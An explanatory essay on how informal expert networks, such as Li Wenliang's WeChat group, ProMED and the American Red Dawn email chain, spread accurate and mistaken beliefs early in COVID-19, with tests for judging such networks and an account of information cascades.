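# How informal expert networks spread accurate and inaccurate beliefs during fast-moving technological crises

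## What informal expert networks are and how to judge them

An informal expert network is a group of people with relevant knowledge who share information and judgments outside any official advisory procedure. Examples include doctors who email one another about an odd cluster of pneumonia and security engineers who trade notes on a spreading computer virus. In a fast-moving crisis, these networks can get evidence to decision-makers days or weeks before an official body reports. They can spread mistakes just as quickly, because messages from trusted acquaintances tend not to go through the checks that official papers do. COVID-19 offers an unusually full record of both, since anyone can now compare what people wrote in January 2020 with what had happened by the end of March.

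### How informal networks differ from official advice

A formal advisory body is a group that a government appoints to advise it under set rules. Britain's main one during the pandemic was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government's chief scientific adviser appoints its members, and its guidelines call for a wide range of disciplines and warn against relying too much on particular experts, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. An informal network has no such appointment process, and people join when somebody adds them to an email thread.

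In practice, SAGE chose its members more like an email group does than the rules suggest. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report of the UK's official COVID-19 inquiry, records that Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were "known". Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SAGE's behavioural science subgroup, told the inquiry that early on there was no time or resource for a systematic search.

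The two differ more clearly in speed. An expert can send a private message in a minute, while a committee needs someone to convene it, set it a question and write up the answer. Two British committees met quickly by committee standards in January 2020. NERVTAG, the standing group on new respiratory viruses, met about the new disease on 13 January, and SAGE held a first, precautionary meeting on 22 January.

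Formal bodies and informal networks differ less clearly in their record-keeping. Formal bodies take minutes, but the public may not see them. The government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020, four months after the first meeting. Hallett notes that Public Health Wales has no comprehensive record of the advice it gave in the early months. An email group may have a better archive, with every message dated to the second, but members can delete embarrassing messages, and outsiders can read the archive only if a member leaks it or an investigator demands it.

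Informal advisers are harder to hold accountable than members of official committees. The Government Office for Science's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) sets out the duties of chairs, members and secretariats, and its *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants’ interests* (2022) lists the personal and business interests that participants had to declare. Nobody can require a friend who texts a minister to accept the same duties or declare interests. Axios' *Pandemic science advice comes under scrutiny* (2021) described a report that found advice from outside SAGE was "less visible" and its role in decisions opaque.

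One person can work through both formal and informal channels. Whitty and Collet-Fenson (2021), in *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies*, write that almost every senior scientist in the British response had an informal network of advice. Chris Whitty was England's chief medical officer and co-chaired SAGE, so this is an insider's account. It is also a favourable one, but it gives concrete examples, such as Indian scientists passing on important information about the Delta variant before they published it.

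### The main forms, and how their members influence one another

Private email groups and chats are the most familiar informal expert networks. Many are trusted circles, meaning small, closed networks whose members rely on one another because they know each other personally or by reputation. The best-known pandemic example is the Red Dawn emails, a thread among American doctors and health officials in early 2020.

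Preprint readers form a looser network. A preprint is a research paper that its authors release before peer review, and in a crisis scientists, journalists and amateurs read and dispute preprints within hours. Early results are attractive because doctors can act on them sooner. Researchers on the British RECOVERY trial announced on 16 June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, and doctors changed their practice long before the final journal paper appeared on 25 February 2021.

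Members of forecasting communities assign probabilities to events and score their predictions against what happens. The best known are superforecasters, whom tournament organisers select for their unusually accurate records. The rationalist community, a network of writers and readers around the forum LessWrong who study reasoning and forecasting, overlaps with these communities.

Personal advisers reach a politician through acquaintance or employment rather than through a committee. According to the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings, in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty AI, was among the people in the British prime minister's office on 14 March 2020.

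Some groups are borderline cases of informal expert networks. Pielke (2023), in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, calls it "shadow" science advice when credentialed experts organise themselves to challenge official advice or policy, often in public, as Independent SAGE did in Britain. He finds that some of these groups bring legitimate expertise, and that one in the Philippines improved decisions, but that others promote fringe views or present a political agenda in scientific language.

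In all of these forms, members read one another, so ten people who agree may not be ten pieces of evidence. Herding means moving towards what others believe or do instead of using one's own evidence. An information cascade is a series of choices in which each person rationally copies earlier ones, so the choices reveal no new private evidence. Double counting means treating several opinions from one source as separate evidence, as when a minister hears the same thing from three advisers who have all read the same preprint. Groupthink is agreement that lasts because members don't challenge it, however strong or weak the evidence. Formal committees are also prone to all four.

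### Why people turn to them

The simplest reason is that no official answer exists yet. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recounts that some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Private firms and the new national cyber security centre shared information largely through informal contacts. By evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name, a faster response than most official procedures allow.

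Early evidence also tends to be held by individuals. Before anyone has written a paper, the people who know most about a new disease are those treating it, and the quickest way to learn from them is through personal contact. Readers who have no time to check a claim rely on whether the sender has been careful before. This shortcut is sensible, but it also allows a respected person's errors to spread.

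Frustration with official channels can also lead experts to form informal networks. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, was unhappy that Scottish ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. Susan Michie, a member of Independent SAGE, said the group was created mainly because SAGE's membership and minutes were secret. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* argues that ministers relied on their own scientists and ignored or excluded many other sources. If so, outside experts would have had few ways to reach ministers except privately.

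People also risk less when they speak privately. A health ministry that raises a false alarm may disrupt trade and lose public trust, while a doctor who does so in an email thread is only slightly embarrassed. People in private networks can therefore speak on weaker evidence. Even if they judged the evidence no better than officials did, they would speak up sooner and be wrong more often.

### COVID-19 from Wuhan to the lockdowns

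| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan, China, announce a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause |
| 13 January 2020 | NERVTAG first meets about the new virus |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus passes from person to person |
| 22 January | SAGE holds its first meeting |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency; the UK records its first confirmed case |
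| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 16 March | The UK government advises people to avoid non-essential contact |
| 23 March | The UK government orders a national lockdown |

The whole sequence took twelve weeks. Delay was harmful because an epidemic that doubles every three and a half days quadruples in a week. According to the inquiry's modelling, reported in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, locking down England one week earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave by about 23,000. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* also reports the inquiry's view that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made lockdown unnecessary. A correct warning in February could have saved many lives if someone had acted on it.

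### Four tests of a network

When people praise a network, they usually combine several judgments: that it was early, that it was right, that it was about as confident as it should have been, and that it made a difference. A network can meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

Earliness can be measured by lead time, which is how long before a stated comparison group a network reached or acted on a correct belief. Lead time depends heavily on the comparison group, so the figure is meaningless unless that group is named. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, recalls emailing two senior colleagues on 3 January 2020, his first day back at work, in a memoir published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). If that email marks the moment his circle took the outbreak seriously, the circle was ten days ahead of NERVTAG's first meeting,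 19 days ahead of SAGE's and 80 days ahead of the British lockdown, but three days behind the officials in Wuhan.

A network can be judged right or wrong only if it made a claim that could turn out false, such as "this will spread widely outside China by March" rather than "this looks worrying." Formal bodies are a natural comparison, but they can also be wrong. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19*, compares SAGE's early advice with the intelligence assessments before the 2003 Iraq War, as cases where government followed flawed expert advice because the advice was welcome and nobody challenged it. A network that was wrong on several points may still have served its readers better than the official source did.

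False alarms matter most for this second test. In a made-up example, five out of 100 outbreaks become pandemics. One network warns about all 100, so it catches every pandemic but raises 95 false alarms. Another warns about 14 outbreaks and catches four of the five pandemics. Someone who looks back only at the pandemics will prefer the first network because it missed none. But its warnings give listeners no information, since an outbreak it warns about has a 5% chance of becoming a pandemic, the same as any other outbreak. When the second network warns about an outbreak, the chance is 4 in 14, or about 29%.

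Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely should occur. A single event can't show whether someone is well calibrated. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of a pandemic in early January 2020 may have been perfectly calibrated, and one who gave 95% may have been reckless and lucky. Judging calibration requires a long list of forecasts that includes the false alarms. Forecasters also have to be compared with each other, because someone who says "5%" about each of the 100 outbreaks above is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the outbreaks apart.

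Only forecasts belong on such a list. Epidemic modellers also produce scenarios, which estimate what would happen under given assumptions, and Hallett found that ministers often mistook these for predictions. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and critics then attacked the modellers when the outcomes did not match. It would be a mistake to count those scenarios as failed forecasts by the modellers, but fair to count them against a network that passed them on as forecasts.

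The remaining test, whether the message changed a decision, is the hardest to apply. Even SAGE's scientists, who had a secretariat and a formal route to ministers, could rarely tell which decisions their advice had affected. Yardley called it "almost entirely a matter of guesswork". For a private message, the evidence is usually the sender's or recipient's recollection, and both people may have reasons to exaggerate its effect. The recipient might also have made the same decision without the warning. The best available check is whether similar decision-makers who did not get the message acted at about the same time. Networks can also persuade people to do the wrong thing, and any count of their influence has to include those cases.

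### Hindsight and selective memory

People tend to study the networks that turned out to be right, because those are the ones they remember and journalists write about. They forget the groups that were confidently wrong. Yet some groups will look like experts through luck alone. If 1,000 groups each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. People tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened. Similarly, someone who was mildly uneasy about the coronavirus in January 2020 may sincerely remember having been sure it would spread.

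Knowing the outcome also changes how earlier warnings look. In his memoir, Farrar counts among the warnings of what was to come the bird flu that struck Vietnam the year after the SARS epidemic, which killed roughly 60% of the people it infected but ended after about 100 cases. That looks like foresight after 2020, but if no pandemic had followed, the same outbreak could have been an example of experts worrying too much. Hindsight is also unfair to those who expected containment. SARS had ended after 774 deaths because people without symptoms seldom passed it on and isolating the sick stopped transmission. Since SARS was the nearest precedent, it was reasonable in the first weeks of 2020 to hope that the new virus would end the same way, though it did not.

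A fair assessment therefore uses dated messages, includes networks that nobody celebrates, and defines what counts as a correct prediction before looking at the results. Few accounts of the pandemic meet that standard, and a striking early email is weaker evidence than it seems until someone has counted the other messages.

### AI as a comparable case

Rapid developments in AI put decision-makers in a similar position. A new system can change what is possible within weeks, a few companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and the few people who can interpret it often know one another. Chatham House draws the parallel for emergencies in particular, because threats on networked systems, like infections, cross borders easily. AI differs from a pandemic in two large ways. Disputes about AI often have no agreed measure and no date by which anyone will know the answer, whereas counts of cases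 and deaths eventually settle many arguments about a pandemic. Many of the people with the best private information about AI also work for companies that stand to gain or lose from what others believe.

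## How private networks noticed the outbreak early

Doctors in Wuhan knew something was wrong about a week before the city told the public. On 24 December 2019, some of them sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's director-general set up. Another hospital reported three strange cases to its district disease control office on 27 December and four more on the 29th. So Chinese officials had the news before any foreign network did, and private messages then carried it out of the city.

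### From a doctors' group chat to WHO

On 30 December Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that pointed to SARS. An image of it reached Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital, and that afternoon he warned a WeChat group of his medical school classmates. In his first message, quoted by Human Rights in China, he wrote that doctors had diagnosed seven cases of SARS connected with the Huanan seafood market. He then wrote that they had confirmed a coronavirus and were still identifying the type. The diagnosis in the first message was wrong, but only slightly, because the virus was closely related to the one that causes SARS.

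Li wanted his classmates to protect themselves and their families. At least two doctors at other Wuhan hospitals, Liu Wen and Xie Linka, sent similar warnings to colleagues that evening.

Hospital officials questioned Li the next day, and on 3 January police made him sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. Police also announced that they had dealt with eight "offenders" who had posted false information. Li fell ill on 10 January after treating an infected patient and died on 7 February, aged 34. China's top disciplinary body later called his reprimand inappropriate, according to Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020). More than 230 of the 4,000 medical staff at his hospital caught the disease, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan, and Caixin attributes this partly to officials restricting information.

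The police acted too late to stop the messages from spreading. At about 2 a.m. on 31 December someone posted a screenshot of them on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. An hour later a doctor at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC) shared the post in a private chat, where Philip Lo, the agency's deputy director-general, saw it. Lo told the Taipei Times (2020) that it seemed more credible than the usual tip-off because the screenshot looked like a leak from a medical chat group and the laboratory report had no date or official stamp, which suggested that a doctor had sent it on as soon as the result came in. Lo correctly judged the post credible from his sense of how doctors talk to one another, though a forger could have produced the same signs.

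The Independent Panel instead says that Taiwanese officials picked up a Chinese news report about a leaked hospital notice. Both accounts may be true. But Taiwan CDC recalls in *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger of* (2020) that it learned online of "at least seven cases", which is Li's number rather than the 27 that Wuhan officials announced later that day.

Taiwanese officials emailed WHO on 31 December and also asked their Chinese counterparts for details. WHO's contact point replied briefly that it had forwarded the information to experts, and the Chinese side sent a press release. Taiwan and WHO later argued about whether the email had warned that the disease passed from person to person. The email contained no explicit warning, but Taiwanese officials said any public health professional could work out the risk from the term "atypical pneumonia" and the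 mention that patients were in isolation. A busy reader might well have missed that implication. Taiwan's actions at home are better evidence of what its officials believed. That same day, they began screening passengers from Wuhan before letting them off the plane.

News of the outbreak also spread through ProMED, an email service on which specialist moderators have posted reports of unusual outbreaks since 1994. Anyone can send in a report, and the moderators don't need a government's permission to publish it. On the evening of 30 December, Marjorie Pollack, then ProMED's deputy editor, found an email from a colleague in Taiwan with a Chinese social media report. In *Unfettered flow* (Burki, 2023), she recalls that she and her colleagues spent the next hour and a half trying to confirm the report elsewhere. She was already treating the disease as something like SARS unless evidence showed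 otherwise.

Her alert, ProMED-mail's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), was a more tentative request for information, based on machine translations of two Chinese news reports. In her comments, Pollack compared the online chatter with the rumours that had preceded SARS and praised the local government for its transparency. She also mentioned a tweet suggesting plague, though she presumed doctors had ruled that out, and asked whether anyone had tested for legionnaires' disease. It was already 31 December in Wuhan, the day hospital officials questioned Li.

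WHO therefore heard about the outbreak on 31 December from Taiwan's email, the ProMED alert, and its own China office, whose staff read the public bulletin that Wuhan officials issued that afternoon. All three came from the same cluster of patients, so treating them as separate reports would have been double counting. The ProMED alert preceded the official bulletin by only hours, and WHO would have learned of the outbreak that day without ProMED.

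The long delays came afterwards. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm spread between people until 20 January. The Independent Panel describes "two worlds operating at very different speeds". One relied on rumour and open data, and the other on confidential verification under international rules. The Panel concludes that WHO could have told countries from the start to assume that the virus was spreading between people.

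### How the Red Dawn group formed and grew

In the United States, the same alerts reached people who had spent years planning for a pandemic. James Lawler, an infectious disease doctor who had served in the White House under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, received one on New Year's Eve and began discussing it with old colleagues. In January, Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, turned these conversations into an email chain, starting with a small group of medical experts and friends, according to The New York Times' *The 'Red Dawn' Emails* (2020). The chain was named Red Dawn after a 1984 film in which American teenagers fight off an invasion.

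U.S. Right to Know (2023), a group that campaigns for access to public records, published a State Department index of emails from the account of Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina and a member of the email chain. The index shows how the chain grew, though only from his inbox. Caneva opened a new thread whenever the old one became unwieldy.

| Thread | Dates | Emails | Average per day |
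|---|---|---|---|
| Red Dawn Call Listening Session | 26 January to 14 February | 139 | 7 |
| Red Dawn Breaking | 16 to 24 February | 137 | 15 |
| Red Dawn Breaking Bad | 24 February to 1 March | 121 | 17 |
| Red Dawn Rising | 29 February to 4 March | 124 | 25 |
| Red Dawn Raging | 5 to 16 March | 204 | 17 |

These counts cover only the main subject line of each thread, and replies under slightly altered ones would raise the March total.

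By 5 March the list had about 50 members, many of whom worked for the government they were trying to warn. Members included officials from the departments of defence, agriculture and state, health officers from California, Texas and Kentucky, and the surgeon general, Jerome Adams.

One exchange from that day, in emails that U.S. Right to Know released, illustrates how the list worked. Shortly after midnight, a new member who had been reading papers and news reports asked whether the virus could insert itself into human DNA and whether someone had engineered it. Baric replied before eight in the morning. He explained that coronaviruses don't insert themselves into human DNA, and wrote that there was "absolutely no evidence" of engineering. An official committee would probably not have answered faster. But Baric gave no references, so anyone without his training had to rely on his reputation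 for both answers, and people still dispute the origin of the virus.

### Mecher's estimates

Carter Mecher, a doctor and senior adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), was one of the most active writers on the chain. On 28 January he compared early Chinese data with influenza and found that the new virus seemed about as transmissible, with a fatality rate like that of the worst flu seasons. "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad," he wrote. *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (Kime, 2020) reports that he also thought the WHO and America's CDC were "behind the curve" and that he wanted to close colleges and universities.

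Mecher wrote on 28 January, two days before WHO declared an international emergency and 48 days before the White House asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. He was less early compared with other observers. China had locked down Wuhan five days earlier, and Helen Branswell, a health reporter who was not on the email chain, had tweeted "Not liking the look of this" on 2 January. Mecher used public figures, not secret information, and was willing to say what he concluded from them.

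In February the group got better data from a cruise ship, the Diamond Princess. A passenger who had left the ship on 25 January tested positive, and soon after it reached Yokohama on 3 February health officials found ten more infections. They confined the passengers to the ship, yet a little over two weeks later the count was 691. Doctors could test a closed population on the ship, including people who felt well, whereas in a city they mostly count people sick enough to seek help. A significant share of the positive tests came from people without symptoms. Mecher and his colleagues concluded that infected travellers could already be spreading the virus unnoticed in American cities.

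On 25 February Mecher sent the group a chart with estimates of up to 1.7 million deaths in the United States, about 0.5% of the population. He based the chart on infection and illness rates from the ship, according to American Oversight's *‘We Are Flying Blind’* (2020). An epidemic that infected half of all Americans and killed 1% of those infected would cause roughly that many deaths.

Three days later he made a similar estimate for military veterans, and this one is easier to take apart. He projected more than 461,000 ill and 30,736 dead, with 221,703 of the ill and 14,780 of the dead in the VA's own system. Both pairs of numbers give one death for every 15 people ill, and the VA's share is 48% in both, so he was evidently multiplying populations by fixed rates. The country had about 19.2 million veterans. Somebody on the chain advised members in March to plan for 40% of people catching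 the virus and therefore to "just double everything" in some attached reports, which implies that those reports had assumed 20%. If Mecher used 20% as well, his totals work out like this:

- 19.2 million veterans × 20% = 3.84 million infected
- 3.84 million × 12% = about 461,000 ill, presumably badly enough to need care
- 3.84 million × 0.8% = about 30,700 dead

Mecher gave only the totals, and the percentages are a reconstruction. But they fit the totals closely, and the death rate they imply was a good estimate for February 2020. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using age-adjusted data*, a preprint that analysed the ship more formally, put deaths at 1.2% of infections on board, with a range from 0.38% to 2.7%. Cruise passengers are older than most people, and the preprint's age-adjusted estimate for China was about 0.5%. Mecher's apparent 0.8% lies between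 the two estimates.

The share of people who would catch the virus was much harder to estimate because it depended on what governments and the public did next, so these figures were scenarios, not forecasts. Doubling that share doubled the projected deaths. In February Lawler told an audience of hospital executives to expect 96 million infections and as many as 480,000 deaths if the country did not respond aggressively. The United States passed 480,000 recorded deaths a year later despite lockdowns, so his figure was probably too low for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop. No one can check Mecher's 1.7 million in the same way because the country did not let the virus spread unchecked.

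### What gave the group its lead

The range of jobs on the list helped. Eva Lee, a mathematician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built models from the cruise ship data. Lawler went aboard the ship to help bring Americans home. Jeffrey Duchin, the public health officer for Seattle, wrote on 1 March that hospital staff there were being exposed to the virus, when most of the country had no known outbreak. A modeller could learn within a day what hospital staff were seeing, without the usual wait for a published report.

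Many members had also worked through the problem together before. Mecher had helped write the Bush administration's pandemic plan, which covered a contagious disease that the government could not contain and that had no vaccine. The plan called for mitigation, which meant slowing the spread by closing schools and keeping people apart. When the ship data convinced these planners that containment had failed, they already knew what they wanted to do. But people who have argued for a policy for more than a decade may be quick to see a reason for it. "You guys made fun of me, screaming to close the schools," Mecher wrote in January, so at least some of his colleagues had thought him too keen.

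Members of the email chain could also speculate. Lawler told ABC News that the chain had "no filters" (*As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save*). He had mocked the comparison of the virus to a bad flu season by listing it beside a description of Pompeii as "a bit of a dust storm". Mecher called himself a "dufus from the VA". Neither man was responsible for announcing the national risk level. Matthew Hepburn, an army infectious disease expert, was more worried than they were about overreacting and losing credibility. He proposed treating the virus as the next pandemic for the time being, since "we can always scale back".

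### Errors and disputes on the chain

Mecher gave up on Seattle too soon. On 2 March, after six deaths there, he wrote that it was "too late" for closures and distancing. Seattle then closed its schools and banned large gatherings, and its first wave stayed far smaller than New York's. He was right that delay was harmful, but wrong to think that the city had only one chance to act and had missed it.

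Lee estimated from cases in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, that the virus was 10 to 30 times deadlier than seasonal flu, and called this "only a lower bound". Seasonal flu kills roughly 0.1% of the people who fall ill with it, so her estimate implied a death rate of at least 1% to 3%. But early counts in Hubei missed many mild cases, which made the virus look deadlier than it was. The same preprint put deaths in China at about 1.1% of cases (range 0.3% to 2.4%). That fits the bottom of Lee's range but gives little support to her claim that the whole range was a lower bound.

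School closures caused the sharpest dispute. In mid-March the CDC questioned the value of closing schools for short periods, which dismayed the group, and most governors closed them anyway. A few days earlier Mecher had asked why almost every other country was closing schools while the United States was not. "I guess it will be an experiment. I really hope I am dead wrong," he wrote in a message that American Oversight obtained. Other countries' closures were weak evidence that closing schools worked, because governments were watching one another that month and many may have been copying each other. Researchers still disagree about how much school closures on their own slowed the virus.

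### Why senior officials did not act

Caneva's email list included 25 federal officials at one time or another, but some of them weren't reading the emails. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, told ABC News that he "didn't pay that much attention" to them. That is plausible, since 20 or so arrived on a busy day and many were long. Dan Hanfling, a biosecurity expert who joined the list in February, said it was hard to tell how much reached the people at the top.

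Officials also had evidence suggesting that the risk was low. Robert Redfield, the CDC director, recalled that his staff had followed 50 to 60 contacts of the first American patient and found none infected. They then traced about 850 contacts of the next 12 patients and found two infections, both in spouses. In mid-February Fauci called the risk "relatively low" because the country had only 13 confirmed cases, though he added that a global pandemic was possible. Branswell, who was chairing the discussion, replied that there was "no force field around China".

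The government had little chance of finding more cases, because the CDC's first test kits gave unreliable results and early screening in many countries concentrated on people with symptoms who had recently travelled to Wuhan. Such screening would have missed someone infected by a neighbour. Fauci still said in July 2020 that his assumption had been reasonable. It was reasonable given the case count, but the count was a poor guide to how far the virus had spread.

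The emails did once seem to change a senior official's mind. In late February Lee told the group about a 20-year-old woman from Wuhan who had no symptoms and had infected five relatives. Robert Kadlec, who led the health department's response, wrote back, "Eva is this true?!" If so, he said, the screening and quarantine effort had a huge hole in it. The New York Times reports that Kadlec and other officials decided the next day to recommend mitigation to President Trump. Before they could brief him, another official warned the public, share prices fell, and Trump was angry. The White House cancelled the briefing, and Trump did not accept the need for mitigation for another three weeks.

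### Alarms that came to nothing

Pollack's rule of treating a suspicious outbreak as SARS until proven otherwise is similar to the American response to swine flu in 1976, when officials prepared for a pandemic that never came. Early that year, a new swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, so in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The government stopped the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 recipients.

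The 1976 alarm counts against Hepburn's assurance that one can always scale back. Officials had months to notice that the virus was not spreading beyond the base, but they went ahead with vaccination. After a president has announced a programme and manufacturers have made the vaccine, stopping means admitting a mistake. The alarm went through official channels, though, so it is not evidence that private networks in particular raise false alarms.

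The 2009 flu virus did spread around the world, but experts at first overestimated its severity. Doctors in Mexico saw the worst cases and missed the mild ones, the same bias that affected the early counts from Hubei. In July 2009 British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the country went on to record 457. American presidential advisers described a plausible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths, while the CDC later estimated about 12,500. The British and American scenarios, too, were for planning and were not predictions, but many officials remembered having frightened people over a mild disease. Someone with that memory could reasonably have discounted an alarming email in February 2020.

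ProMED's archive is a more direct check, because it also includes alerts that turned out to be unimportant. Its greatest success before COVID-19 was in February 2003, when a moderator passed on a rumour from a teachers' chat room about deaths in Guangzhou. Within 24 hours, provincial officials acknowledged 305 cases of what became known as SARS. In an ordinary week in January 2023, its posts covered diphtheria in Nigeria, suspected squirrelpox in Scotland and unexplained spots on American maize. That November, as the Greek City Times (2023) reported, it warned of "undiagnosed pneumonia" in Chinese children, in nearly the same words as in 2019. Chinese officials soon told WHO that they had found only known pathogens. The alert was still reasonable, because requesting information takes little effort, whereas closing a country's schools on the same evidence would be very disruptive.

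No comparable archive exists for private email groups. The Red Dawn messages are public because journalists and campaigners asked for them once the pandemic had made them interesting, and because many members worked for public bodies that had to hand them over. The New York Times then chose eight key exchanges from more than 80 pages. Several members had served in government during earlier outbreaks, including around 2009, but nobody has published a collection of their private messages from those years, which would show how often they had sounded as certain as they did in 2020. Nobody knows how many equally qualified groups decided in January 2020 that the virus would fade away like SARS, because nobody had a reason to ask for their emails.

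## How copying turns many opinions into one

When governments around the world closed their schools in March 2020, outsiders couldn't easily tell how many had weighed the evidence themselves and how many had copied their neighbours. Even sensible people with good evidence of their own can copy one another.

### A cascade, step by step

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first. The second person sees that choice, decides that it cancels out her own tip, and chooses A because it started with slightly better odds. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the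 third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) reached a similar result without the initial lean. Suppose doctors take turns saying whether a new disease will spread widely, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each doctor has one private clue, perhaps from her own ward, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. She hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own clue.

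The first doctor follows her clue. The second does too, because she goes with her own clue even when it conflicts with the first answer and leaves her torn. Everyone can therefore work out both clues from the first two answers. If both doctors said yes, the third has two clues for yes before she looks at her own. If hers says no, the count is still two to one, which makes yes 70% likely, so she says yes. She would have said yes whatever her clue, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position. The same is true of every later doctor, so they all say yes. If the first two doctors disagree, their clues cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

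The first two clues are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and in conflict the other 42% of the time. A conflict returns the group to where it started, so the probability that a cascade is wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. The chance that a cascade has begun is 58% after two doctors, 82% after four and 93% after six. On average, only three or four doctors contribute evidence, however long the line is.

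If 15 doctors instead wrote down their answers independently, the majority would be wrong only about 5% of the time. Copying therefore makes the group's answer about three times as likely to be wrong. Yet each doctor who copies benefits, because she would be wrong 30% of the time if she relied on her clue alone. She has no selfish reason to stop, but her copying harms the people after her, who never learn what she knew.

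The 16% figure depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and his co-authors assumed that people then toss a coin. The second doctor's yes may therefore be only the result of a coin toss, but the third doctor still follows it. If each clue is right 70% of the time, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time.

It is hard to prove that any real case of copying is a cascade, because real people, unlike those in this story, are sometimes careless or afraid to disagree. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since 1992, lists some likely examples. Patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. In a field experiment, professional traders in Chicago followed other people's wrong choices instead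 of their own information.

How much a group learns depends on the order in which people speak. If the person with the best clue goes first, everyone else copies her and the group learns nothing more. If she is only slightly better informed than the others, everyone from the third person on would be better off if she knew slightly less, because the second person would then use his own clue and reveal it. In trusted circles, the most respected member is often the first person others ask. On the Red Dawn chain, after Ralph Baric dismissed the idea of an engineered virus, a member with a half-formed doubt had good reason to keep it to herself, but members who deferred to him could not help catch any mistake he made.

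### How cascades break

A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. Even after 1,000 doctors have said yes, the evidence for yes is still only two clues. If a laboratory then publishes a result that points to no and is about as reliable as one doctor's clue, the lead falls to one. The next doctor whose own clue points to no now has equal evidence on both sides, so she follows her own clue, and the others can again learn something from her answer. In the coin-toss version, even a slightly weaker result would be enough, because the cascade may rest on one clue and a toss. This fragility helps distinguish a cascade from social pressure, which usually grows harder to resist as more people join in.

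Regular public evidence therefore greatly improves the odds of a correct cascade. The 1992 paper includes a calculation for 1,000 people, each with a clue that is right 75% of the time. Without any public evidence, they end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public clue over the whole sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Very early public evidence can do harm, however. If an agency announces a weak finding before anyone has spoken, the first few people may follow it instead of their own clues, and those who come later lose more than they gain. For this reason, Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that health authorities should always rush out uncertain findings. They mention the oat bran craze, which followed early reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol. The argument is weaker in an epidemic than for dietary advice, because waiting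 also does harm.

People with unusually strong evidence can also break a cascade if they speak after it has started. A doctor who has seen a patient with no travel history test positive can discount the view that the virus is still abroad, however many colleagues hold it. If there is no limit to how strong some people's evidence can be, the group will eventually settle on the truth. But the theorem behind this result doesn't specify how long that takes, and it may take too long to help in a crisis.

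Groups can also avoid cascades by saying more than yes or no. If the first two doctors said yes, a third doctor with a "yes" clue should put the chance of yes at 93%, while one with a "no" clue should put it at 70%. Both would vote yes, but a fourth doctor who hears the percentage can tell which clue the third had. But extra options don't always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that an attractive middle option can make people settle sooner. "Monitor the situation closely" may be such an option.

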